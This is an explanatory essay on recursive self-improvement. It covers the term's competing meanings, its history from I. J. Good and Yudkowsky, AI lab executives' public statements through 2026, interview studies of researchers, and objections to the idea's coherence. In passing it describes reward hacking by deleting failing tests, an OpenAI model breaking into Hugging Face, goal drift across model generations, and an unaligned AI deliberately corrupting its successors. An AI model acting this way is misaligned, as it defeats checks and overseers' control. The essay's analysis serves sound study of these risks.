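# What AI lab staff say about recursive self-improvement, and whether the concept is coherent

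## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement increases its ability to make the next one. In 2025 and 2026, staff and executives at AI companies began to say publicly that this process is starting, or that they intend to start it. Critics respond that the term has no definite meaning, or that it describes something impossible.

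Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, two researchers sorted recent uses of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). They found that writers agree only that RSI involves feedback, in which the abilities of existing models help to make better models. Some writers use the term for any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people. The two researchers decided to avoid it as a technical term. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of the subject, instead applies "RSI" to everything from research in which people still do almost all the work to research in which they do none, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

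So a company can report RSI and a critic can deny that any has occurred, both in good faith, because they define the term differently. Companies have not always made their meaning clear. When OpenAI published two pieces on RSI on the same day in September 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that one of them never spelled out the abbreviation.

### How companies build a large model

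A large language model is a neural network. It consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the billions of numbers those operations use. Engineers write the architecture in ordinary code that other engineers can read. The weights instead start out random, and a training program adjusts them.

Staff first gather enormous amounts of text, code and images, remove junk and duplicates, and decide how much of each kind of data to use. Next, in pretraining, a program shows the network a stretch of text and has it predict the next word or piece of a word. The program measures how far off the prediction was, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months.

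A pretrained model continues text fluently but is not yet very useful for doing work, so companies train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks in a practice environment, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic grader scores each attempt, perhaps by running a set of tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Somebody has to build the environments and the graders, and a poorly designed grader rewards cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that deletes the failing tests can score as well as one that fixes the bug.

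Finally, engineers place the trained model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do much more in a good harness than in a poor one.

Researchers run experiments throughout this process because they cannot predict from theory which data mixture or architecture will work best. They try variations on small models, keep what helps, and hope it also helps at full size. These experiments compete with large training runs and paying customers for computing power.

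An AI could in principle improve any of these parts, and AI has already improved several. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which researchers used AI to find better rules for adjusting the weights, find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices (which makes up most of a neural network's computation), help write the code of new systems, and run experiments that improve a system step by step. In each case the AI worked on the tools and methods for making models. It did not edit its own weights directly, which would have been difficult because nobody can yet read the weights of a large model the way a programmer reads code.

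### From Good to the seed AI

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in the 1960s, in a paper that opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. In the argument, which MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reproduces, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

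Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at everything, but his argument relies only on its skill at designing machines. A system that surpassed people at AI research but was bad at poetry would serve just as well, so a company can aim to automate AI research without first building a machine that is superior at everything. Good also says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better it would be, what resources it would take or how soon it would arrive. Whether improvement accelerates or peters out depends on those quantities.

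Nothing in Good's picture edits itself. In the abstract of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, one generation of machines designs the next, and he declines to guess what principles the later ones will use. (He did guess that the first would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), brought the idea of self-editing to prominence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons AIs might pass the human level very quickly, along with extra hardware and the speed advantage of transistors over neurons. The book relied on a theory from a companion text of the same year, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on the rationalist forum LessWrong, defines a seed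 AI as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. According to the entry, it could begin with minimal intelligence and pass the human level over many rounds.

Seven years later, during a long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky explained in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) what he thought was new about such a system. In his example, an AI that writes a chess program applies the knowledge and algorithms it already has, and writing the program does not change them. But if the AI improves the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve its own memories, it can install the new version in itself and start the next task with a better memory.

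Natural selection built the human brain, and the brain solves problems by a very different process. In Yudkowsky's machine the two processes become one, because the mind's own design is one of the problems it works on. He contrasted this with the invention of agriculture, which supported more inventors but didn't change their brains. He described what the machine would do as "rewriting your own source code in RAM" (the memory that holds a program while it runs).

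Many people told Yudkowsky that humanity had been improving itself recursively for millennia. He replied that they first had to accept that this was a different process from AI self-improvement before anyone could argue about whether the two would behave alike. But he also had trouble saying exactly what counted as recursion. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky moved between a mathematical definition and a looser one, in which two things help each other grow. Yudkowsky answered that recursion is a matter of degree. He proposed asking whether the chip maker Intel's progress would change tremendously or only by a small fraction if it had far more or far less computing power. Hanson replied that he did not know where "fractional" stopped and "tremendous" began. The people whose definitions METR collected in 2026 still disagree about how much feedback is enough to count as recursive self-improvement.

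### Three activities under one name

The companies then built neural networks, which fitted the idea of a seed AI badly. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists neural networks among the architectures that would have a harder time improving themselves, because nobody designed them for that purpose. People kept using the phrase "recursive self-improvement," and it came to cover three activities that need separate names.

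*Self-rewriting*, the strict sense, means that a running system changes its own program or design. *Successor-building*, Good's version, means that AI systems do the research that produces the next model, with little human direction. *AI-assisted research*, the weakest sense, means that people direct the research and AI tools speed it up.

A post on LessWrong, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, makes a similar distinction. In "easy RSI", AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AIs. In "hard RSI", an AI rewrites itself into a more efficient version with the same memories and goals, which involves more than adjusting the values of its weights. The post's example, which it describes as completely unrealistic, is a language model that replaces one of its standard components with a different type of network without losing its abilities. Easy RSI extends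 what companies already do, whereas hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks. Commenters disputed the boundary. One asked how creating a new version of yourself differs from creating a successor. The reply was that GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy RSI, while GPT-5 changing into something else without losing the information in its weights would be hard RSI. Another commenter saw a continuum and pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already writes most of the code used to improve it.

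Simon Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that people now say RSI whenever AI automates AI research, although Yudkowsky meant a system that understands and rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Current models, he argues, have no special insight into their own workings. An automated researcher might realise that its working memory is too small but know no better than a human how to enlarge it. It might spend most of its time curating data, tuning settings and improving RL environments, as human researchers do. Lermen does not find this reassuring, because he still expects automated research to speed up AI progress substantially. But he thinks the argument for a very fast takeoff was about RSI in the narrow sense and does not fully apply to automated research.

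He is right about the history, at least regarding Yudkowsky, though the idea of AI building its successors is older and goes back to Good. The looser usage is harder to defend when it includes AI-assisted research, which is the source of much of the phrase's recent popularity. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic published figures on how much more code its engineers were producing with AI. The researcher Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI-written code does not yet amount to genuine RSI, because humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

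### One speed-up, three standards

Suppose an AI makes a training program run 10% faster, so that a run of 100 days now takes about 91.

An engineer suspected that one routine was slow, the AI wrote a faster version, and she tested it and put it to use. That is enough to count as AI-assisted research. Her company gets its next model nine days sooner, or spends the nine days on more training and gets a slightly better one. The episode is part of a *recursive* process only if the next model is better than the last at finding such speed-ups, and nine days of extra training contribute only a little to that.

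To build its successor, the AI would also have to do the engineer's part. It would have to notice that the program is slow, judge that speed matters more this month than cleaner data, check that the faster program still produces an equally good model, and adopt it. It would also have to handle everything else involved in making a model, from choosing the data mixture to deciding to abandon a failing run. The finished model would then build the next one.

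The example is not self-rewriting, because the training program is not part of the running AI. The AI that sped up that program keeps the same weights and runs at the same speed. If it instead sped up the software that computes its own answers and switched to the new version, it would run 10% faster but reason no better. Yudkowsky made this point with an optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into fast machine code. A compiler applied to its own code gets faster once, perhaps by 50%, and then never improves again, because the faster version finds the same optimisations as the slower one. Self-rewriting is recursive only when an edit makes the system better at devising the next one. An AI agent can partly achieve this by rewriting its harness, which is readable code. To go further, it would have to change its architecture or weights without destroying what it has learned.

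None of the three names implies a particular rate of progress. AI-assisted research could speed progress up a great deal, and self-rewriting could stop after one edit.

### Whether goals carry over

The senses also differ in what happens to an AI's goals, and so in the safety problem each one poses. In successor-building, the old model's goals are not copied into the new one. A model trained from scratch acquires its dispositions from the data, environments and graders that its predecessor assembled, and if a grader has a flaw, the more capable new model is well placed to find it. Lermen expects older AIs to face the alignment problem human developers face now, which is getting a new system to have the goals its makers intended, with possible drift at every generation. He thinks self-rewriting might be more tractable in this one respect, because a system that understands its own design probably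 also understands how that design encodes its preferences.

*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* goes further and claims that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment at all, since the AI modifies itself and creates no successor. This follows from the definition, which stipulates that memories and goals stay the same, but it does not show that a real system could modify itself without changing them. An old version of the Alignment Forum's seed AI entry argues that an AI able to predict that a modification would change its goal would not want the modification, because it would judge the change by its current goal. That gives the AI a motive to be careful, but not the ability to foresee the effects of each edit. Yudkowsky regarded that ability as an unsolved problem in 2008, when he wrote that a safe system would need to keep its ultimate values intact through "a billion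 sequential self-modifications" and that this required new mathematics. An AI that preserved its goals perfectly would also preserve bad ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post mentioned the AI 2027 forecast, in which an AI is already misaligned before it starts producing its next version.

The same post sees some hope in successor-building, because an AI would have a reason to help humans solve alignment and slow the race down if it cared about its own survival and could not be sure that its successor would share its goals. Both conditions are guesses about systems that do not exist yet, and one commenter doubted that the earlier AIs in the forecast would recognise their own interests.

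In AI-assisted research, people still choose the data and the objectives, so they remain responsible for a new model's goals. But their control depends on how well they check the AI's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that RSI could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it, and a model that writes most of the training code might be able to do this while people are still nominally in charge.

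## What AI lab staff have said in public

Staff at AI companies usually mean AI-assisted research when they say that RSI is happening, and successor-building when they say that it is coming. Two Associated Press reporters found the same split among the leading companies' definitions that METR found among writers (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, ABC News, 2026).

Some speakers use the phrase to report progress, others to predict a date or announce a plan. Such statements don't necessarily urge the industry to go fast, though they are easy to read that way. Someone who expects RSI in 2027 may dread it, and a company that says AI writes most of its code may still want people to decide what the code is for.

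### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote about self-improving machines in 2015, the year he co-founded the company. He called recursive self-improvement "a powerful force" and warned that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". He suggested regulation that would require self-improving software to wait for human intervention before each iteration, although he doubted that such rules would prevent anything but accidents. A LessWrong post, *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement*, later collected these passages because they seemed hard to reconcile with something Altman had just told a journalist.

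In a footnote to his book *On the Edge* (2024), the journalist Nate Silver reported that Sam Altman had called self-improving AI "really scary" and had said that OpenAI wasn't pursuing it. Silver quoted only the words "really scary" and paraphrased the rest. He explained self-improvement as training an AI on how to make a better AI, which would include an AI building its successor.

The person who posted the footnote had understood that automating AI research was explicitly part of OpenAI's plan, and guessed that the two men had misunderstood each other. The post also quoted a press report about an internal OpenAI document that described plans to test a project called Strawberry on the work of software and machine-learning engineers. A commenter tried to reconcile these accounts by suggesting that Altman may have been ruling out a model that improves itself continuously without human intervention,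 and didn't object to using each model to help build the next. That fits his 2015 proposal, but nothing in the footnote confirms it.

By June 2025 Altman was describing a version of the process as under way. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity". Kahn (2025) explained in the Fortune article *Past the event horizon?* that "takeoff" is jargon for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. But Altman was talking about AI-assisted research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from a system that updates its own code autonomously. He cited scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times as productive.

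The adjective "larval" adds a prediction to the description, since a larva normally grows into an adult. Evidence that scientists work faster with AI supports only the description. Kahn thought Altman might be right, and pointed to an agent built by the researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, which edited its own code and got better at programming tests. But that agent is an example of self-rewriting, so its test scores have little bearing on whether human researchers with AI tools will speed up AI progress.

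In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company was therefore planning to build AI that could develop its own successors, or something close to it.

In June 2026, the website gentic.news reported a stronger claim by OpenAI, that it was observing RSI. According to the site, OpenAI gave no examples or measurements and did not name the systems involved, and the quoted document was not public. The report therefore shows at most that someone at OpenAI said RSI was already happening.

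Altman sounded more enthusiastic that summer. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast "Relentless" in July. "I've been waiting for this my whole life." The singularity is a loose term for a point beyond which technological change becomes too fast to foresee, so he was making no definite claim about RSI. Axios quoted him in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which used "full RSI" to mean AI building its own successors. Axios wrote that the industry had not reached full RSI and that humans were still selecting the research goals.

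On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built the intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system or pause it. OpenAI was reporting AI-assisted research, and it repeated the March 2028 goal in the same announcement.

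OpenAI gave reasons for automating research, such as help with alignment and with defences against dangerous AI, but added that these reasons "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely with aligned systems, and that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Yet near the end of the post it wrote, "Making and understanding progress toward aligned RSI is important for our mission."

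A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November 2026. In it, the company warned readers not to take its reporting on RSI as a sign that it intended to pursue full RSI. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra's safety documentation the day before and had classified the model as "High" for AI self-improvement, the first externally deployed model to which it had given that rating.

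These statements are consistent only if the reader notices which kind of RSI each one refers to. OpenAI wants *aligned* RSI, is not sure that it wants *rapid* RSI, and disclaims an intention to pursue *full* RSI. It has committed to building an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Such a system would supply most of what a closed loop needs, and the remaining step would be for people to stop supervising it. The November disclaimer therefore leaves the main decision, whether to end supervision, for later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nonetheless wrote without qualification that OpenAI, like many AI companies, has been pursuing RSI. He described the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, a more independent role than OpenAI gave it.

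### Google

Google executives have disagreed more in tone than in substance. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said of RSI, "All the leading labs are quite focused on that," in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He expected clear gains in the speed of research. Axios explained RSI in that article as systems that materially accelerate their own development, a looser definition than the one it gave three months later. Good programming tools might meet the looser definition.

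On 1 August, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, gave a financial reason for taking RSI seriously. At a summit on AI agents in Berkeley, the computer scientist Dawn Song asked him whether the industry could sustain its spending on data centres and chips. Sekhon called the build-out "the biggest scientific bet our civilization has ever made", according to a blog post by the company Lightsource (2026), and ranked it above the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. He acknowledged that the railways had cost more, but said people already knew how to build them.

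*Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*, Efrati's article in The Information, quotes Sekhon as saying that RSI was a "key part of the investment thesis". The Next Web, citing the same report, worded this slightly differently, saying that RSI was "becoming" a key component. Sekhon also conceded that current AI revenue could not sustain the spending and that the industry might hit an "air pocket", a period when the money has been spent but the income has not yet arrived.

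His technical claims were more modest. *谷歌DeepMind高管* (Bao, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, described true RSI as a model redesigning its whole architecture and developing new models by itself. Sekhon said that current technology was far from this. He said models could already help design parts of other models, which he saw as a precursor to RSI and compared to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines. He expected RSI within the next few years and thought it unwise to bet against it.

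Sekhon's argument explains why a company might spend about $200 billion in a year, the figure Bao gave for Google, but it is weaker as evidence that RSI will arrive. If current revenue cannot justify the spending, the rest of the justification has to come from a belief in RSI, and the people spending the money have a strong interest in that belief. However, Sekhon raised the weak point himself, which someone merely promoting the thesis would probably have left out.

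On a panel at the same summit, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both said that RSI could arrive in 2027 or 2028, Bao reported. These predictions are about successor-building, and in Bao's account neither man said the dates would be good news.

Google's most quoted remark came from its co-founder Sergey Brin, who works on the company's Gemini models. In a discussion that Google published on 14 October 2026 about its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, he said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", in The Random Archivist's transcription. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Brin also said that developers and the model were working closely together on the next version, and he cited as evidence the smaller Flash models that Google had released before Argon. He was describing AI-assisted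 research and suggesting that it had begun to reinforce itself.

Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on RSI and on AI for science, went further in a post on X, writing that Argon was part of its own development and that RSI speeds up when the team that refines a trained model starts asking for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. Every research team is normally short of chips, so a team that would rather have more of Argon's time must find the model's work very useful.

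But a team can badly want a tool that doesn't speed up the whole laboratory, because other steps in the research may still cause delays. DeepMind's own safety report on Argon, which iXBT cited alongside both men's remarks, had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, was more cautious when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him about Brin's claim. "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," he replied. In the full transcript, he qualifies this with "today, in a continuum" and describes "RSI loops along with AI researchers" in various parts of model development, with agents and people working together. He expected further progress along the continuum into the next year.

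That is almost the same view as Brin's, though Brin emphasized that the process had started and Pichai emphasized how much of it remained. Kantrowitz's newsletter, Big Technology, ran the remark under the heading "Full recursive self-improvement is far away" and presented Pichai as disagreeing with people who think an intelligence explosion is imminent. He may well disagree with them, but he gave no date, and even a lot of remaining progress can happen quickly if the pace is increasing. On Alphabet's earnings call of 28 October, according to The Random Archivist, Pichai said that AI was already speeding up training and releases and that he expected RSI to accelerate them further over the next twelve months.

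Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, made the strongest claim about the present. In a Financial Times interview published on 30 November and summarised in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he attributed the company's faster model development and better results to advances in RSI, by which he meant AI systems that help develop future models. He also said that human oversight would remain essential. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the Argon report, in which DeepMind had credited that model's above-trend performance to more investment and computing power. Google released further models between the report and the interview, so the situation may have changed, but an executive's attribution isn't enough to establish whether it did.

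### Anthropic and xAI

At Davos on 20 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintained that AI could perform at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), his reason was that AI was getting better at writing code and doing research, which would create a self-improvement loop. Hassabis, on the same stage, gave a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He agreed that coding and mathematics were advancing rapidly but thought the natural sciences would be harder. They therefore disagreed partly about how far skill at coding carries over to the rest of research.

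Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* said that AI able to build itself "could bring enormous good for the world", in science, healthcare and other fields. It also warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. Both statements are about AI that builds its own successors, not about what Anthropic's staff were doing at the time.

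Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, shortened his forecast for full RSI on 12 October. The Random Archivist reports that he had thought it more likely to arrive in 2028 but now thought 2027 more likely. He had thought AI might become excellent at coding without acquiring a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running, but new results on AI's scientific creativity and judgement changed his mind.

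One source of evidence was TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgement. Performance had recently doubled about every three months when measured by how much computing the experiments needed. The doubling time was 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget. These results are a good reason to move a forecast forward by a year if one trusts the first measure, but a weaker reason if one trusts the second.

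Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has talked about the process with fewer reservations. In March 2026 he said of the company's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" on model improvement, as ABC News reported. That describes a move from AI-assisted research towards AI building its own successors. By late July he was also saying, "We are in the Singularity."

### How many endorse speed

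The table sorts these statements by what the speaker was doing and by the sense of RSI that best fits the words.

| Speaker | Date | What the statement does | Sense of RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | Reports progress | AI-assisted research |
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Predicts | Successor-building |
| Musk, xAI | March 2026 | Reports progress | Moving towards successor-building |
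| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Reports what companies are working on | AI-assisted research or more |
| Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | Celebrates | None specified |
| Sekhon, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Predicts and justifies spending | Successor-building |
| Vinyals, Google DeepMind; Zaremba, OpenAI | August 2026 | Predict | Successor-building |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Reports progress and announces a plan | AI-assisted research now, successor-building later |
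| Clark, Anthropic | October 2026 | Predicts | Successor-building |
| Brin, Google | October 2026 | Reports progress | AI-assisted research |
| Jain, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Reports progress and celebrates | AI-assisted research |
| Pichai, Google | October 2026 | Reports progress and its limits | AI-assisted research now |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Disclaims a plan | Closed loop |
| Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Reports progress | AI-assisted research |

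None of them says that RSI should arrive as soon as possible. Altman's delight in July comes close in tone, but he was welcoming something he believed had already happened. The Associated Press reporters judged that Musk "seems more eager to forge ahead", though in the words they quoted he describes what xAI was doing and doesn't argue that others should do it faster. Hassabis did ask for acceleration in his May interview, but he was talking about safety work.

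Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest to arguing for speed, in an essay published the same day as the company's September post. Kahn quotes him as saying that the strongest case for training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems". Pachocki also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. A week later several heads of AI companies joined a public call to slow the technology down.

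A company can move fast without recommending speed. OpenAI's March 2028 goal and Google's spending both commit the companies to a pace. Most of the people quoted here are executives, who choose their words knowing that investors and regulators will read them. Their caution about speed is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary researchers think.

### What researchers said in interviews

Anonymous interviews avoid part of that problem. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven were research scientists at what the study calls frontier AI companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, from professors to doctoral students. The other five worked at large technology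 companies, a start-up or nonprofits.

The interviewers gave every participant the same definitions, which makes the answers easier to interpret than most public remarks. For example, they defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which successive AI systems are built faster and faster, eventually with no need for people.

Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In his newsletter, The Attack Surface, Field explained that AI's capabilities could improve much faster than people's ability to oversee or govern them. Since only five participants did not name this risk, at least six of the eleven current and former company researchers did. People who build these systems can therefore expect automated research and also fear it, which is another reason not to treat a forecast as an endorsement.

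The participants largely agreed on how AI would advance. Seventeen described it progressing gradually, first becoming very good at coding and then taking over more of the research. Field and colleagues divide this progression into three stages. In the first, tools speed up researchers who still check everything. In the second, AI handles parts of a project while people choose the direction. In the third, AI runs complete research cycles. One academic expected that people would be the bottleneck by then and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

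Beyond that, participants disagreed about how soon the last stage would come and how quickly AI would improve once it did. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. This split has at least two possible explanations. Company researchers use models that the public hasn't seen, so they may know more. They may also have joined these companies because they already believed in rapid progress, and they work among colleagues who share that belief. The interviews included too few people from each group to distinguish between these explanations.

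Recruitment also makes the headline number less representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven agreed to talk. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects, including one on self-improving models. Ten more came through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, but each route still favoured people who already found the subject important, and safety contacts would tend to find it worrying. Twenty out of 25 is therefore good evidence that serious researchers hold this concern, but a poor estimate of the share of all AI researchers who do.

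According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected AI with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would keep research-capable models to themselves, only half thought they would, and a fifth expected public release. For the counts in its figures, the study used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts into such categories, including "unsure".

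Twelve participants mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for secrecy, since a company that sells an automated researcher also speeds up its rivals. Ten mentioned computing power. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries, in which case a company would earn more by using the model than by renting it out. A start-up founder thought the pressure to sell access was stronger, because AI companies have to keep raising billions of dollars and investors want to see revenue. Others expected leaks, or pointed to the industry's habit of boasting.

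If labs become more secretive, as some expect, their public statements will become a less reliable guide to recursive self-improvement just as it becomes more important. So far, labs seem to boast about their progress more than they hide it, although outsiders can't easily check claims about unreleased models.

Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies the security risks of advanced AI, collected a much more specific forecast from company staff in October 2026. According to iXBT, the specialists Gladstone questioned at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected RSI to begin in earnest within 3 to 12 months, or sooner if governments did not slow it down. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described Gladstone's report to TIME readers as a rare look at how companies that warn about self-improving AI are trying to build it.

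Counting from the report's publication, that means between January and October 2027. Clark's preferred year fits that window, as does the early end of the range Vinyals and Zaremba gave. But the window ends before March 2028, when OpenAI plans to have an automated researcher that still works under supervision. Either Gladstone's respondents expect the companies to beat OpenAI's public schedule, or they count something less than a system that can run the research by itself as RSI.

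iXBT reported neither how many people Gladstone had questioned nor how it had chosen them, and both matter a great deal here. Twelve months is a short time in which to be wrong, and a firm known for its warnings about AI could easily attract the employees who are most alarmed. Until the selection is clear, the forecast is best read as the view of some well-placed insiders, and it says little about how common that view is among their colleagues.

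## Is the concept coherent?

A forecast such as Gladstone's can be right or wrong only if "RSI" means something definite and could happen. Critics raise three objections that often get mixed together: that the term has no fixed meaning, that the process is impossible in principle, and that it is possible but will not happen.

Anyone who objects that RSI has never been observed has to give up the claims that it is impossible or meaningless. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that sixty years after Good's paper the record contains "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion, and that no AI has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. Counting instances requires knowing what would qualify as one. The paper also calls the intelligence explosion "an elegant theoretical possibility". More evidence could answer its objection, but the claims that RSI is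 impossible or meaningless need a different kind of reply.

### Can a system see itself from outside?

In a 2026 post, *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea*, Bill Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, argued that RSI is impossible. He asked how an AI would work out what code to write, and allowed that some kind of evolutionary search might do it. But he suspected that people who talk about RSI imagine an AI that sees its own code as a programmer would, from a "transcendental" viewpoint outside itself.

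The post includes a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose replies supply much of the argument. According to that argument, a system must understand its own design from the outside to redesign itself. But it can't be both the thing under analysis and the framework that analyses it, because something always stays out of view. The replies compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. On this view, no system can redesign itself, and people will have to keep supplying the outside view.

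The first premise is false, because a program can improve a design without understanding it, by making random changes, measuring the results and keeping whatever works. Even the replies in Benzon's post describe this method, evolutionary search, as recursive self-improvement "in a limited and well-defined sense", limited because people specify what counts as better. The idea therefore has a well-defined version, though a limited one, so it isn't incoherent.

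The post also describes how people became better thinkers by inventing writing, calculation and computers, without examining their neurons. It contrasts this with RSI, but an AI could improve in much the same way, by writing itself better tools or a better system for storing notes.

The Gödel premise fails too. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene proved that for any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. In effect, one can write a program that obtains its own complete text and computes with it. The simplest example is a quine, which prints its own source code. It contains a template and an instruction to fill the template with a copy of the template's own text.

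Zhang and colleagues choose a more useful *f*. It simulates a program for a limited number of steps, since an arbitrary program might run forever, then scores the result and alters the program in response. If the scoring and altering are computable and always finish, Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program does all this to itself.

A program can both perform an analysis and be its subject, though limits of the kind Gödel found still apply. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no single method can determine, for every program and every change, whether the change is an improvement. But human programmers face similar limits. No method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, yet programmers still make programs faster by testing the particular changes they make, and an AI could do the same.

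An AI that designs the next model avoids the problem because it is examining something other than itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how recursive improvement can take place across a whole research operation that includes AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

The replies in Benzon's post also point out that a model could not read its own weights, which is a serious obstacle to self-rewriting. But the people who build large models can't read the weights either, and they have still built better ones using other means, such as experiments and test scores. An AI could in principle use these too.

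The same reply works against *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), which points out that a trained model is frozen. The OpenAI model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing from it. The individual model doesn't improve, but it could still help to train a better one. Riemer and Peter add that people start every training or engineering loop in which models take part. If they are right, that describes how companies work today, and a company could change it.

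Benzon's original question still leaves the difficulty of how an AI would know that a change was an improvement. A clock can show that a program runs faster, but there is no equally simple test of whether a model has become a better researcher. The researcher Yang told Der Spiegel that a second reason today's systems do not achieve genuine RSI is that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. Evaluation is a skill that comes in degrees, so AI could get better at it.

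### Is intelligence something to turn up?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". His own summary, quoted in the blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, starts from the claim that intelligence is "situational", meaning that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation, and that the environment is currently what limits our intelligence. If he is right, improving only the brain, or only a machine's program, would not cause an intelligence explosion.

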